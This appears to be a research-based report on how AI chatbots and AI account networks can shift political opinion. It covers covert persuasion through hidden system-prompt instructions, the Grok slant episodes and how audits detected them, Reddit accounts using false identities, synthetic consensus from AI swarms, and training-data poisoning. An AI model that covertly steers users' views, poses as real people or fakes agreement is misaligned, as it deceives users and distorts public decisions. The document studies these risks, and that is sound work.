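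The covert group shifted by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The overt conversation produced a shift of 0.36 SD, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.41. In the covert group, none of the seven interim weekly surveys showed an effect, and there was no clear sign of one building up.

### Why the covert effect was ten times smaller

About half of the covert group never met an argument for the side the researchers had assigned. Some mentions of basic income did not argue that side, so the share of people who met a relevant argument was below 60%. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people it reached, its effect on them was about 0.068 SD (0.034 divided by 0.51). Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of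 about five between 0.068 and 0.36.

The factor of two is much more certain than the factor of five. The confidence interval for the 0.068 estimate runs from zero to 0.136, and if the true value were 0.136, the overt conversation would be less than three times as effective.

Sentences naming basic income typically totaled only 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Repetition did not make up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people predicted to give the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

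An earlier trial on the same service suggests that secrecy alone does not explain why the effect shrank. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The instruction was hidden in this trial too, but the whole conversation was about social media.

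Timing may also explain part of the factor of five. Participants answered questions about basic income immediately after the overt conversation, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 SD. Taken at face value, this estimate would attribute a factor of about two to fading and two and a half to the weaker message. But people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the result as causal.

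### What the users noticed

Even this restrained campaign made the chatbot look worse. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated it 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These changes are small, but each is at least three times as large as the chatbot's effect on opinions. The group's use of the chatbot did not detectably fall during the eight weeks, although the payments gave them a reason to continue.

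A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would notice. People who talked to the overt chatbot rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than other people rated a chatbot discussing a neutral subject. Velez and colleagues also used the overt instruction to generate a new reply to the opening message of each of 437 covert conversations. A separate AI, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the overt ones.

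A real campaign might have a smaller or larger effect than this experiment. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, and researchers don't pay ordinary users to talk or steer them towards economics. But a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of relying on a short instruction, or have it draw on slanted sources. Its users might also have trusted the product for years rather than weeks. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

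### What it costs to win over a voter

A campaign that does not own a popular chatbot has to pay to reach people. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people this way by combining experimental results with the cost of finding an audience. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

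The researchers then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which comes to $3.68 each including about five cents of computing. If every conversation had the lasting 5-point effect measured in the experiment, 20 conversations would produce one extra supporter, at a cost of about $74. The researchers made similar estimates for three other methods.

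| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

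The chatbot's advantage comes from the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where people are waiting to watch something else. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If half the chatbot's effect were lost outside a survey, its cost would double to between $96 and $148, and most of its advantage over the $100 advert would disappear.

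It is reasonable to discount the chatbot's effect somewhat. Someone who agrees to a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, but Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. However, in later benchmarking experiments with newer models, they found chatbots about 50% more persuasive than an advert on the same question of college fees. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third.

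Older methods are easier to expand because the audience does not have to volunteer. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot more than one message. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain roughly 5,500 votes.

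The size of the older methods' lead depends on the same discount, however. On the 1% assumption, the YouTube campaign would win 21,000 votes. The researchers calculate that showing the paid Meta advert to half of all American adults would win 57,000 if the response rate held up. Advertising comes out far ahead only with a milder discount, such as the experts' median, at which the same YouTube campaign would win about 294,000.

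### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

The company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to buy attention if users raise political subjects themselves. Figures for Anthropic's Claude show that they rarely do, except close to an election.

| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
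| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Requests for whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

The spring figure comes from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), which uses data that Anthropic released. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the Election Day figures from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The first two rows differ so much mainly because the September category is far broader. All these figures describe one company's users, who may not resemble ChatGPT's much larger audience.

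These figures are also shares of conversations, and a subject that takes up few conversations can still reach many people over time. In the basic income experiment, 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of participants in eight weeks.

Conversations about elections rose tenfold between late September and Election Day, which helps a persuader because effects have little time to fade before people vote. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they used chatbots for local races with little news coverage. One man in West Virginia spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT.

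A voter who asks a chatbot about two judicial candidates they have never heard of has little reason to reject the answer. They are likely both to receive the message and to accept it, which is seldom true in a presidential race. They may also see few competing messages. If chatbots are already changing election results, they are most likely doing so in small contests like this, though nobody has yet measured it.

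A chatbot could also influence voters without changing average opinion. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a user's existing leaning. If it did this equally for both sides, everyone could become more confident while the average stayed the same.

### Looking for effects in the 2026 midterms

If AI is as persuasive as experiments suggest, its effects should be visible outside them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for these effects after the midterms and concluded that they were missing. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are persuasion on "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, while most people a campaign approaches are trying to get away from it.

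The best evidence that effects shrink across a whole public comes from text messages. A campaign can text voters who never asked to hear from it, and an AI can hold thousands of these conversations at once. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using AI this way. But one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli. Of those, between 10% and 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

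If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as people did in the British experiments, average opinion among the targeted voters would shift by about 0.2 points. If only those who stayed engaged moved, the shift would be at most 0.04 points. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people expect AI to revolutionise political texting, while some in the trade consider texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

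Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. We also can't infer much from adverts about the effect of a conversation with an AI.

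The expected effect was small in any case. At $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would win over about 1.9 million people. If 40% to 45% of adults voted, as is usual in a midterm, that is less than 2% of voters, and a four-point polling error could easily hide it. Even this is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues measured opinions on policies, and views of candidates are likely to be harder to change.

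Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT and attracted almost no real audience. Like the text messages, these campaigns failed because few people paid attention to them. They don't show that AI arguments stop persuading people who do listen outside experiments.

An unusual case suggests that AI arguments can work very well. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. People on that forum have already agreed to listen, so the case involved none of the difficulties of a campaign text. Linch still gives more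 weight to the general lack of visible effects, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

### When a small shift is enough

An effect too small to see in national results could still decide a close vote. Velez and colleagues make this point about their own finding, which they compare in size to the effect of campaign adverts on candidates' popularity. In their hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion moved an estimated 1% of people to the chatbot's side. The confidence interval ran from 1.6% moving away from that side to 3.7% moving toward it.

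Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and No would normally win by 505,000 to 495,000. A company's chatbot spends eight weeks covertly arguing for Yes with 200,000 people who favour No. The experiment's figures already include users who never came across an argument, so they don't need to be lowered again to account for such people in this group. Each person who switches from No to Yes changes the margin by two votes.

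| Effect on the 200,000 | Change in Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6% (bottom of the interval) | −3,200 | No wins by 16,400 |
| 1% (central estimate) | +2,000 | No wins by 6,000 |
| 3.7% (top of the interval) | +7,400 | Yes wins by 4,800 |

For Yes to win, the effect must be more than 2.5%. That is above the central estimate but well within the interval, so the experiment is consistent with covert persuasion reversing this result, achieving nothing or backfiring. If the margin were 2,000 votes instead of 10,000, the central estimate would be enough to reverse the result.

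Open persuasion would need far fewer people. At the 21% rate of the open conversation, about 24,000 conversations with No supporters would reverse the 10,000-vote margin. But on Meta, fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advert went on to have a proper conversation. At that rate, the campaign would have to show the advert to about 2.7 million people, and the referendum has only a million voters. Texting all 505,000 No supporters would bring fewer than 9,000 replies at a 1.7% reply rate.

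Effects of this size are also very hard to measure. The final comparison for the covert group involved 2,566 people, and its margin of error on the vote question was nearly three times the estimated effect. An experiment of the same design would need around 37,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 percentage point.

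## How one system or many coordinated accounts can move opinion together

The estimates so far add up separate conversations, as if people never discussed the AI's arguments with each other. They leave out the effect of millions of people consulting the same model, whose slant pushes them all in one direction. They also leave out networks of artificial accounts, which can change people's idea of what everyone else thinks.

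### Why a shared slant does not cancel out

Suppose 10,000 people each consult a different adviser about a policy and fully adopt that adviser's bias. If the biases are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points, many people will move by several points, but shifts in opposite directions will almost cancel. The average of n independent biases has an SD of σ/√n, where σ is the SD of a single bias, so average opinion would typically shift by about 5/√10,000 = 0.05 points. If all 10,000 people instead consult one model with a bias of 5 points, they all shift in the same direction and average opinion moves by the full 5 points.

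Real human advisers are less independent than this, since many read the same newspapers. If every pair of biases has correlation ρ, the SD of the average is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). A correlation of 0.1 leaves an average bias of about 1.6 points, and adding more advisers would hardly reduce it. The shared model would then shift opinion about three times as far as the human advisers, rather than a hundred times.

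Competition between AI companies probably does little to make their models' influences on opinion cancel out, because the models mostly lean in the same directions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models from five families to draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the meaning of the human original. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, and the families had largely similar slants, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Asking a model for its views does not always reveal its slant. The models wrote favourable statements about atheism on request, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it.

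Users may also choose different models along party lines. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. If half the public used a model with a 5-point slant to the right and half used one with a 5-point slant to the left, average opinion would not change, but the two halves would end up 10 points further apart. The models themselves could also move apart if each company trained its model on feedback from its own users.

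### Experiments with slanted assistants

A slant matters only if users absorb it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on the now very old model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. For half of these users, the assistant's suggestions argued that social media is good, and for the other half that it is bad.

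People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue, in a given sentence, for the position its suggestions favoured. Their own opinions also shifted, by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted a person's likely view, only 30% considered them unbalanced.

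Newer experiments by some of the same researchers found a larger effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. A slanted assistant moved their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, including among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes did little to protect them. The shift is about as large as the one from the open conversation about basic income, although the subjects differ. It is far larger than the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments, probably in part because everyone in these experiments was already writing about the issue.

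Writing assistants can also pass a slant on to readers. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI their opinions on political proposals, and the AI turned those opinions into paragraphs. Participants could edit each paragraph until it reflected their views, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually slightly.

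Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested politically biased chatbots on 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants played a mayor dividing spare city funds between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then revised it. Nobody told them the chatbot might be biased. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot leaned towards the other party.

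| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the chatbot's bias, but only four differed reliably from the changes made by people who used the neutral chatbot. Those four were the changes on education in both parties, on veterans among Democrats and on public safety among Republicans.

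The same participants discussed political topics that few of them knew much about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The slanted chatbots again moved opinion in most cases. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction. Companies may therefore influence opinion without intending to. People who recognised that their chatbot was biased were no less affected by it.

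*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a result in the same direction on a much smaller scale. Of the 27 people whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of the 29 people whose chatbot was balanced.

People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are debating an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant debated the same AI, but some believed they were talking with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, which gave them little reason to try to change it.

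### How a slant can spread from person to person

People who use a slanted model also influence people who don't. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI edits posts before anyone else reads them. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion from the one they started with and the edited posts of the people they follow:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the edited posts

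λ measures stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI pulls every post part of the way towards a fixed position of its own, and m is the share of the distance that remains afterwards. If everyone is equally stubborn and no one has more total influence than anyone else, the eventual shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off bias multiplied by (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

For example, suppose the public's average opinion is 40 and an AI pulls every post a tenth of the way towards 80, so that m is 0.9. The first round of editing raises the average opinion expressed in posts by 4 points. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and average opinion settles 7.6 points higher than it began. If λ is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4/0.64, or about 0.6, and average opinion rises only 2.5 points. The network therefore amplifies the slant when people are fairly impressionable and dampens it when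 they are stubborn.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the eventual shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That shift could still be small if the original bias was tiny. The simulated users also took every edited post at face value, whereas real readers might learn to discount them. The amplification in this work was only simulated, although the slants came from real AI output.

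### What the Grok episode revealed

A company can slant a chatbot's answers with one edit to its system prompt, the standing instructions for all its conversations. The "white genocide" episode began with such a change at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it wrote about white genocide in South Africa.

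The edit was powerful because it made Grok's replies uniform, but this also made it detectable. Chatbot answers normally vary, so Golbeck concluded from the near-identical points in Grok's replies that someone had written them into its instructions. The replies had largely stopped by the next day. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an employee's unauthorised change and promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

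This edit was clumsy, and a slant that appears only in relevant conversations is harder to spot. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect" and to distrust the mainstream media. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained of a shift to the right after Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Measuring the change took systematic testing. The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok with xAI's successive prompts. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to an extract quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

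Tsirtsis and colleagues traced another slant largely to one sentence in Grok's instructions. They tested the "Explain this post" feature of the social network X, in which Grok gives background on other people's posts, using 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's comments supported the pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than the pro-choice ones. The researchers then removed each of the feature's four guidelines in turn. Most of the gap came from the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", and without it they detected no reliable bias.

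Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can in principle detect it. These audits support this, although the second depended on xAI having published the feature's instructions. Audits also take time, and people keep reading the answers in the meantime, often without seeing any other check. In *Asking Grok* (2026), only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about had received a Community Note, a correction written by other X users. None of this work measured whether Grok's readers changed their minds.

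### Synthetic consensus

A shared model influences people as an adviser, while artificial accounts can influence them by posing as the public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they tended to post the same text at the same times.

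A swarm can create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. Agreement is persuasive partly because it is normally evidence. Suppose a person thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each of ten strangers judges such claims correctly 60% of the time. Each stranger who endorses the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If all ten endorse it independently, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion, and the probability is at most 60%. A reader who can't tell the two cases apart will be far too confident, even if their reasoning is otherwise sound.

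Apparent agreement can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Jakesch and colleagues cite classic research in which people went along with a majority against their better judgement. When people keep quiet about an unpopular view, others see fewer dissenters, so the false majority looks bigger. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that a swarm could harass opponents out of the discussion. They also assert that people rely more on their peers' opinions than on evidence, but they offer no experiment showing how much of this effect artificial accounts can produce.

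### Committed minorities and tipping points

An experiment on naming is the best-known evidence that a small, determined group can change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, paid ten groups of about 20 people to agree on a name for something. Once a group settled on one, the researchers' accomplices began insisting on another. The accomplices failed when they made up less than 25% of the group, but when they reached about 25%, most of the others abruptly switched.

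A simple model explains why the change is abrupt. In each round, everyone in a large group meets five others at random. They use the new name in the next round if at least three of the five used it, except for the committed minority, who always use it. The table shows the share of the whole group using the new name.

| Round | Committed minority of 15% | Committed minority of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 25% |
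| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 61% |
| 7 | 20% | Over 99% |

Each person who switches to the new name makes it more common, which makes others more likely to switch. With a minority of 15%, this process soon stalls, but with 25% it continues until nearly everyone has switched. The threshold here is between 16% and 17%, and it would change with a different rule for switching.

Other work suggests there is no universal threshold. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, gives estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In the mathematical model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), the threshold could be very low, depending on how readily people changed their views and on the size of the groups they met in. When AI agents played a similar naming game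 with one another in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the AI model and on which name was already established.

The 25% figure probably doesn't carry over to political opinion in a large public. The participants earned money by matching one another and had no reason to prefer either name. A voter, however, has interests and past commitments, and loses little by disagreeing with strangers. Centola and colleagues also explain that everyone in a group could meet everyone else. In a country, most people hear mainly from those they already know, so a new view has to gain acceptance in many separate circles.

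The result is more relevant to small communities and to customs that depend on matching other people, such as which words or jokes are acceptable in a forum. Fifty artificial accounts would make up a quarter of a forum with 150 real members, but a country of 60 million people would need 20 million of them for the same share. However, readers notice the share of posts rather than the share of accounts. If 2% of accounts posted 16 times as often as the others, they would write about a quarter of all posts.

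### What real campaigns have achieved

The best measurement of a real campaign predates modern AI. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake accounts on Twitter. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits that human labour placed on such operations. But the Russian accounts also failed to reach most people, and writing more posts doesn't guarantee a wider audience.

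AI has increased the output of some campaigns. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite a state-backed operation that published more articles after it adopted AI, while readers in a survey experiment found them no less credible. These findings concern the volume and quality of the articles, not whether they changed opinions. Schroeder and colleagues report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale, and they expect campaigns that combine human organisers with AI to come first.

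Some operations may be aimed at AI models rather than human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects training text for AI models. If this works, false agreement among websites could bias a model that millions of people consult.

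A swarm could also influence policy without persuading the public. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so most people there would not encounter a swarm directly. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that those who are online include many journalists, officials and politicians, who may mistake a synthetic consensus for national opinion.

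## How quickly persuaded people drift back, and what correction does

Researchers have tested whether opinions changed by an AI drift back over time and whether a correction can undo the change, and the results vary greatly by topic. None of the follow-ups below tracked people who had encountered a network of artificial accounts, so they can't show how long the effects of a synthetic consensus last.

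### What remains after weeks and months

The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all their participants to a new survey. 2,782 people from the three policy experiments (about 69%) rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, or five months for people in the experiment with professional canvassers.

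| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

In the second round of donations, after about four and a half months, people who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence. The original gap was 14.7 pence, so at most about a third of it remained.

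The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up, and almost a third of the people from the policy experiments did not reply. But people who had talked with the AI were as likely to reply as those who had talked with a human. An effect that lasts ten months is also good evidence that the persuasion was real, since few participants would remember which answer the researchers had seemed to want.

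Shorter follow-ups show that much of the loss happens early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month in two separate sets of conversations with GPT-4o. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues on college fees, 38% remained after five weeks.

The most detailed record of how persuasion fades comes from the social media trial by Velez and colleagues, who repeated their questions six times after removing the chatbot's hidden instruction. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks, and it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in surveys five to eight weeks after the first measurement. At about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

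Velez and colleagues also planned to ask about basic income again four weeks after their main experiment ended. They cancelled that survey because the effect of the covert arguments was already so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

Conversations about conspiracy theories have produced the most durable change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a comparison group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

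The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. Average belief at two months was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Even if everyone who did not reply had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Those figures are from 2024. A September 2026 correction, issued with *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduced the two samples to 748 and 1,346 believers. The researchers still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later.

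Two newer experiments found no fading over two weeks, but neither is precise. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked with a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements. The effect was slightly larger two weeks later than at first, but people's answers had become so variable that the later result only just reached statistical significance. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 participants either were encouraged by an AI to reflect on how they might be wrong or did a comparison task. The increase in humility, about 0.4 SD, was the same size after 14 days, though the margin of error allows for the loss of up to half of it.

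### Persuasion has no single half-life

The simplest model of fading is steady exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same share of its size every month. If an effect shrinks from E₀ to E in t months, its half-life is:

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀/E)

Assuming exponential decay, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months gives a half-life of 10 × 0.693 / 1.915, or about 3.6 months. Given the confidence interval around the 1.9 points, the half-life could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.1 months.

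A half-life of 3.6 months can be tested against the shorter follow-ups. The last column of the table shows a different model, explained below.

| Subject | Time since first measurement | Share of effect left | Predicted by a 3.6-month half-life | Predicted by fast and slow fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 88% | 51% |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 83% | 39% |
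| College fees | 5 weeks | 38% | 80% | 35% |
| Social media | 8 weeks | 35% | 70% | 23% |
| Social media | 9 weeks | 16% | 67% | 21% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% | 68% | 22% |

A constant half-life fits these results badly. Changes in opinion on policies and social media faded much faster in the first weeks than it predicts, while changes in belief about conspiracy theories did not fade when it predicts they would. Even a half-life of 2.0 months, the shortest that the ten-month result allows, would leave 71% of an effect after one month.

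A faster steady rate of decay doesn't fit the results either. If only 39% of the effect remained after each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but 1.9 points were left.

The model in the last column divides the effect into two parts. It assumes that 15% does not fade at all during the period and that the other 85% halves every 17 days. With t in months, the formula is:

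share left = 0.15 + 0.85 × (1/2)^(t/0.55)

These numbers reproduce the results at one month and ten months, so only the other rows test the model. It fits those fairly well, except for conspiracy theories. However, the curve is only a rough summary, because the experiments used different AI models, subjects and populations, and the later social media results have wide margins of error.

Because persuasion fades quickly at first, campaigns have a reason to persuade people close to the election. On this curve, a conversation that moves opinion by 13 points would still have an effect of about 10 points after a week, but only about 3 points after two months. The one-week figure is less certain because none of these political follow-ups took place that soon.

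### Why some changes last longer

John Zaller's account of public opinion could also explain the rapid early loss. Zaller argues that most people do not have a settled answer to every political question. When surveyed, they construct an answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Straight after a conversation with an AI, many of those considerations will be the AI's arguments. A month later, people have forgotten some of these arguments and picked up other considerations from the news and their friends.

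People should drift back more slowly if they thought carefully about the argument that persuaded them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, distinguishes evaluating arguments carefully from relying on cues such as a speaker's confidence. Someone who works through an argument connects it to things they already know and can later reconstruct the conclusion from the reasons, which is harder for someone who relied on a cue. In experiments that Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty published in 1992, people who enjoy thinking kept their new attitudes for longer and resisted a later counterargument better.

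If this theory is right, AI persuasion might fade unusually fast, because the AI's long, instant replies gave people less opportunity to examine each claim than the human debaters' short, slow ones did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the AI nevertheless retained at least as large a share of its effect as the debaters did. But this is a weak test, because the debaters could have retained anything from nothing to about a quarter of theirs.

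The conversations about conspiracy theories fit the theory better. Participants had to write down their evidence and read a reply to it, which probably required more thought than agreeing or disagreeing with a policy they had rarely considered.

Repeating a persuasive message can renew its effect before it disappears. Repetition also makes a claim more familiar, and people tend to find familiar claims easier to believe. Suppose a chatbot has one persuasive conversation with a user every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 39% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total effect right after each conversation would approach 12.9/(1 − 0.39), or about 21 points, and would fall to about 8 points before the next one.

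Real effects may not add up like this. In a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, agreement with a message rose over the first few repetitions and then fell. In the basic income experiment, too, the effect of covert arguments showed no clear sign of growing over eight weeks. Repetition might work better from several apparently independent sources, because listeners would be less likely to tire of one persuader.

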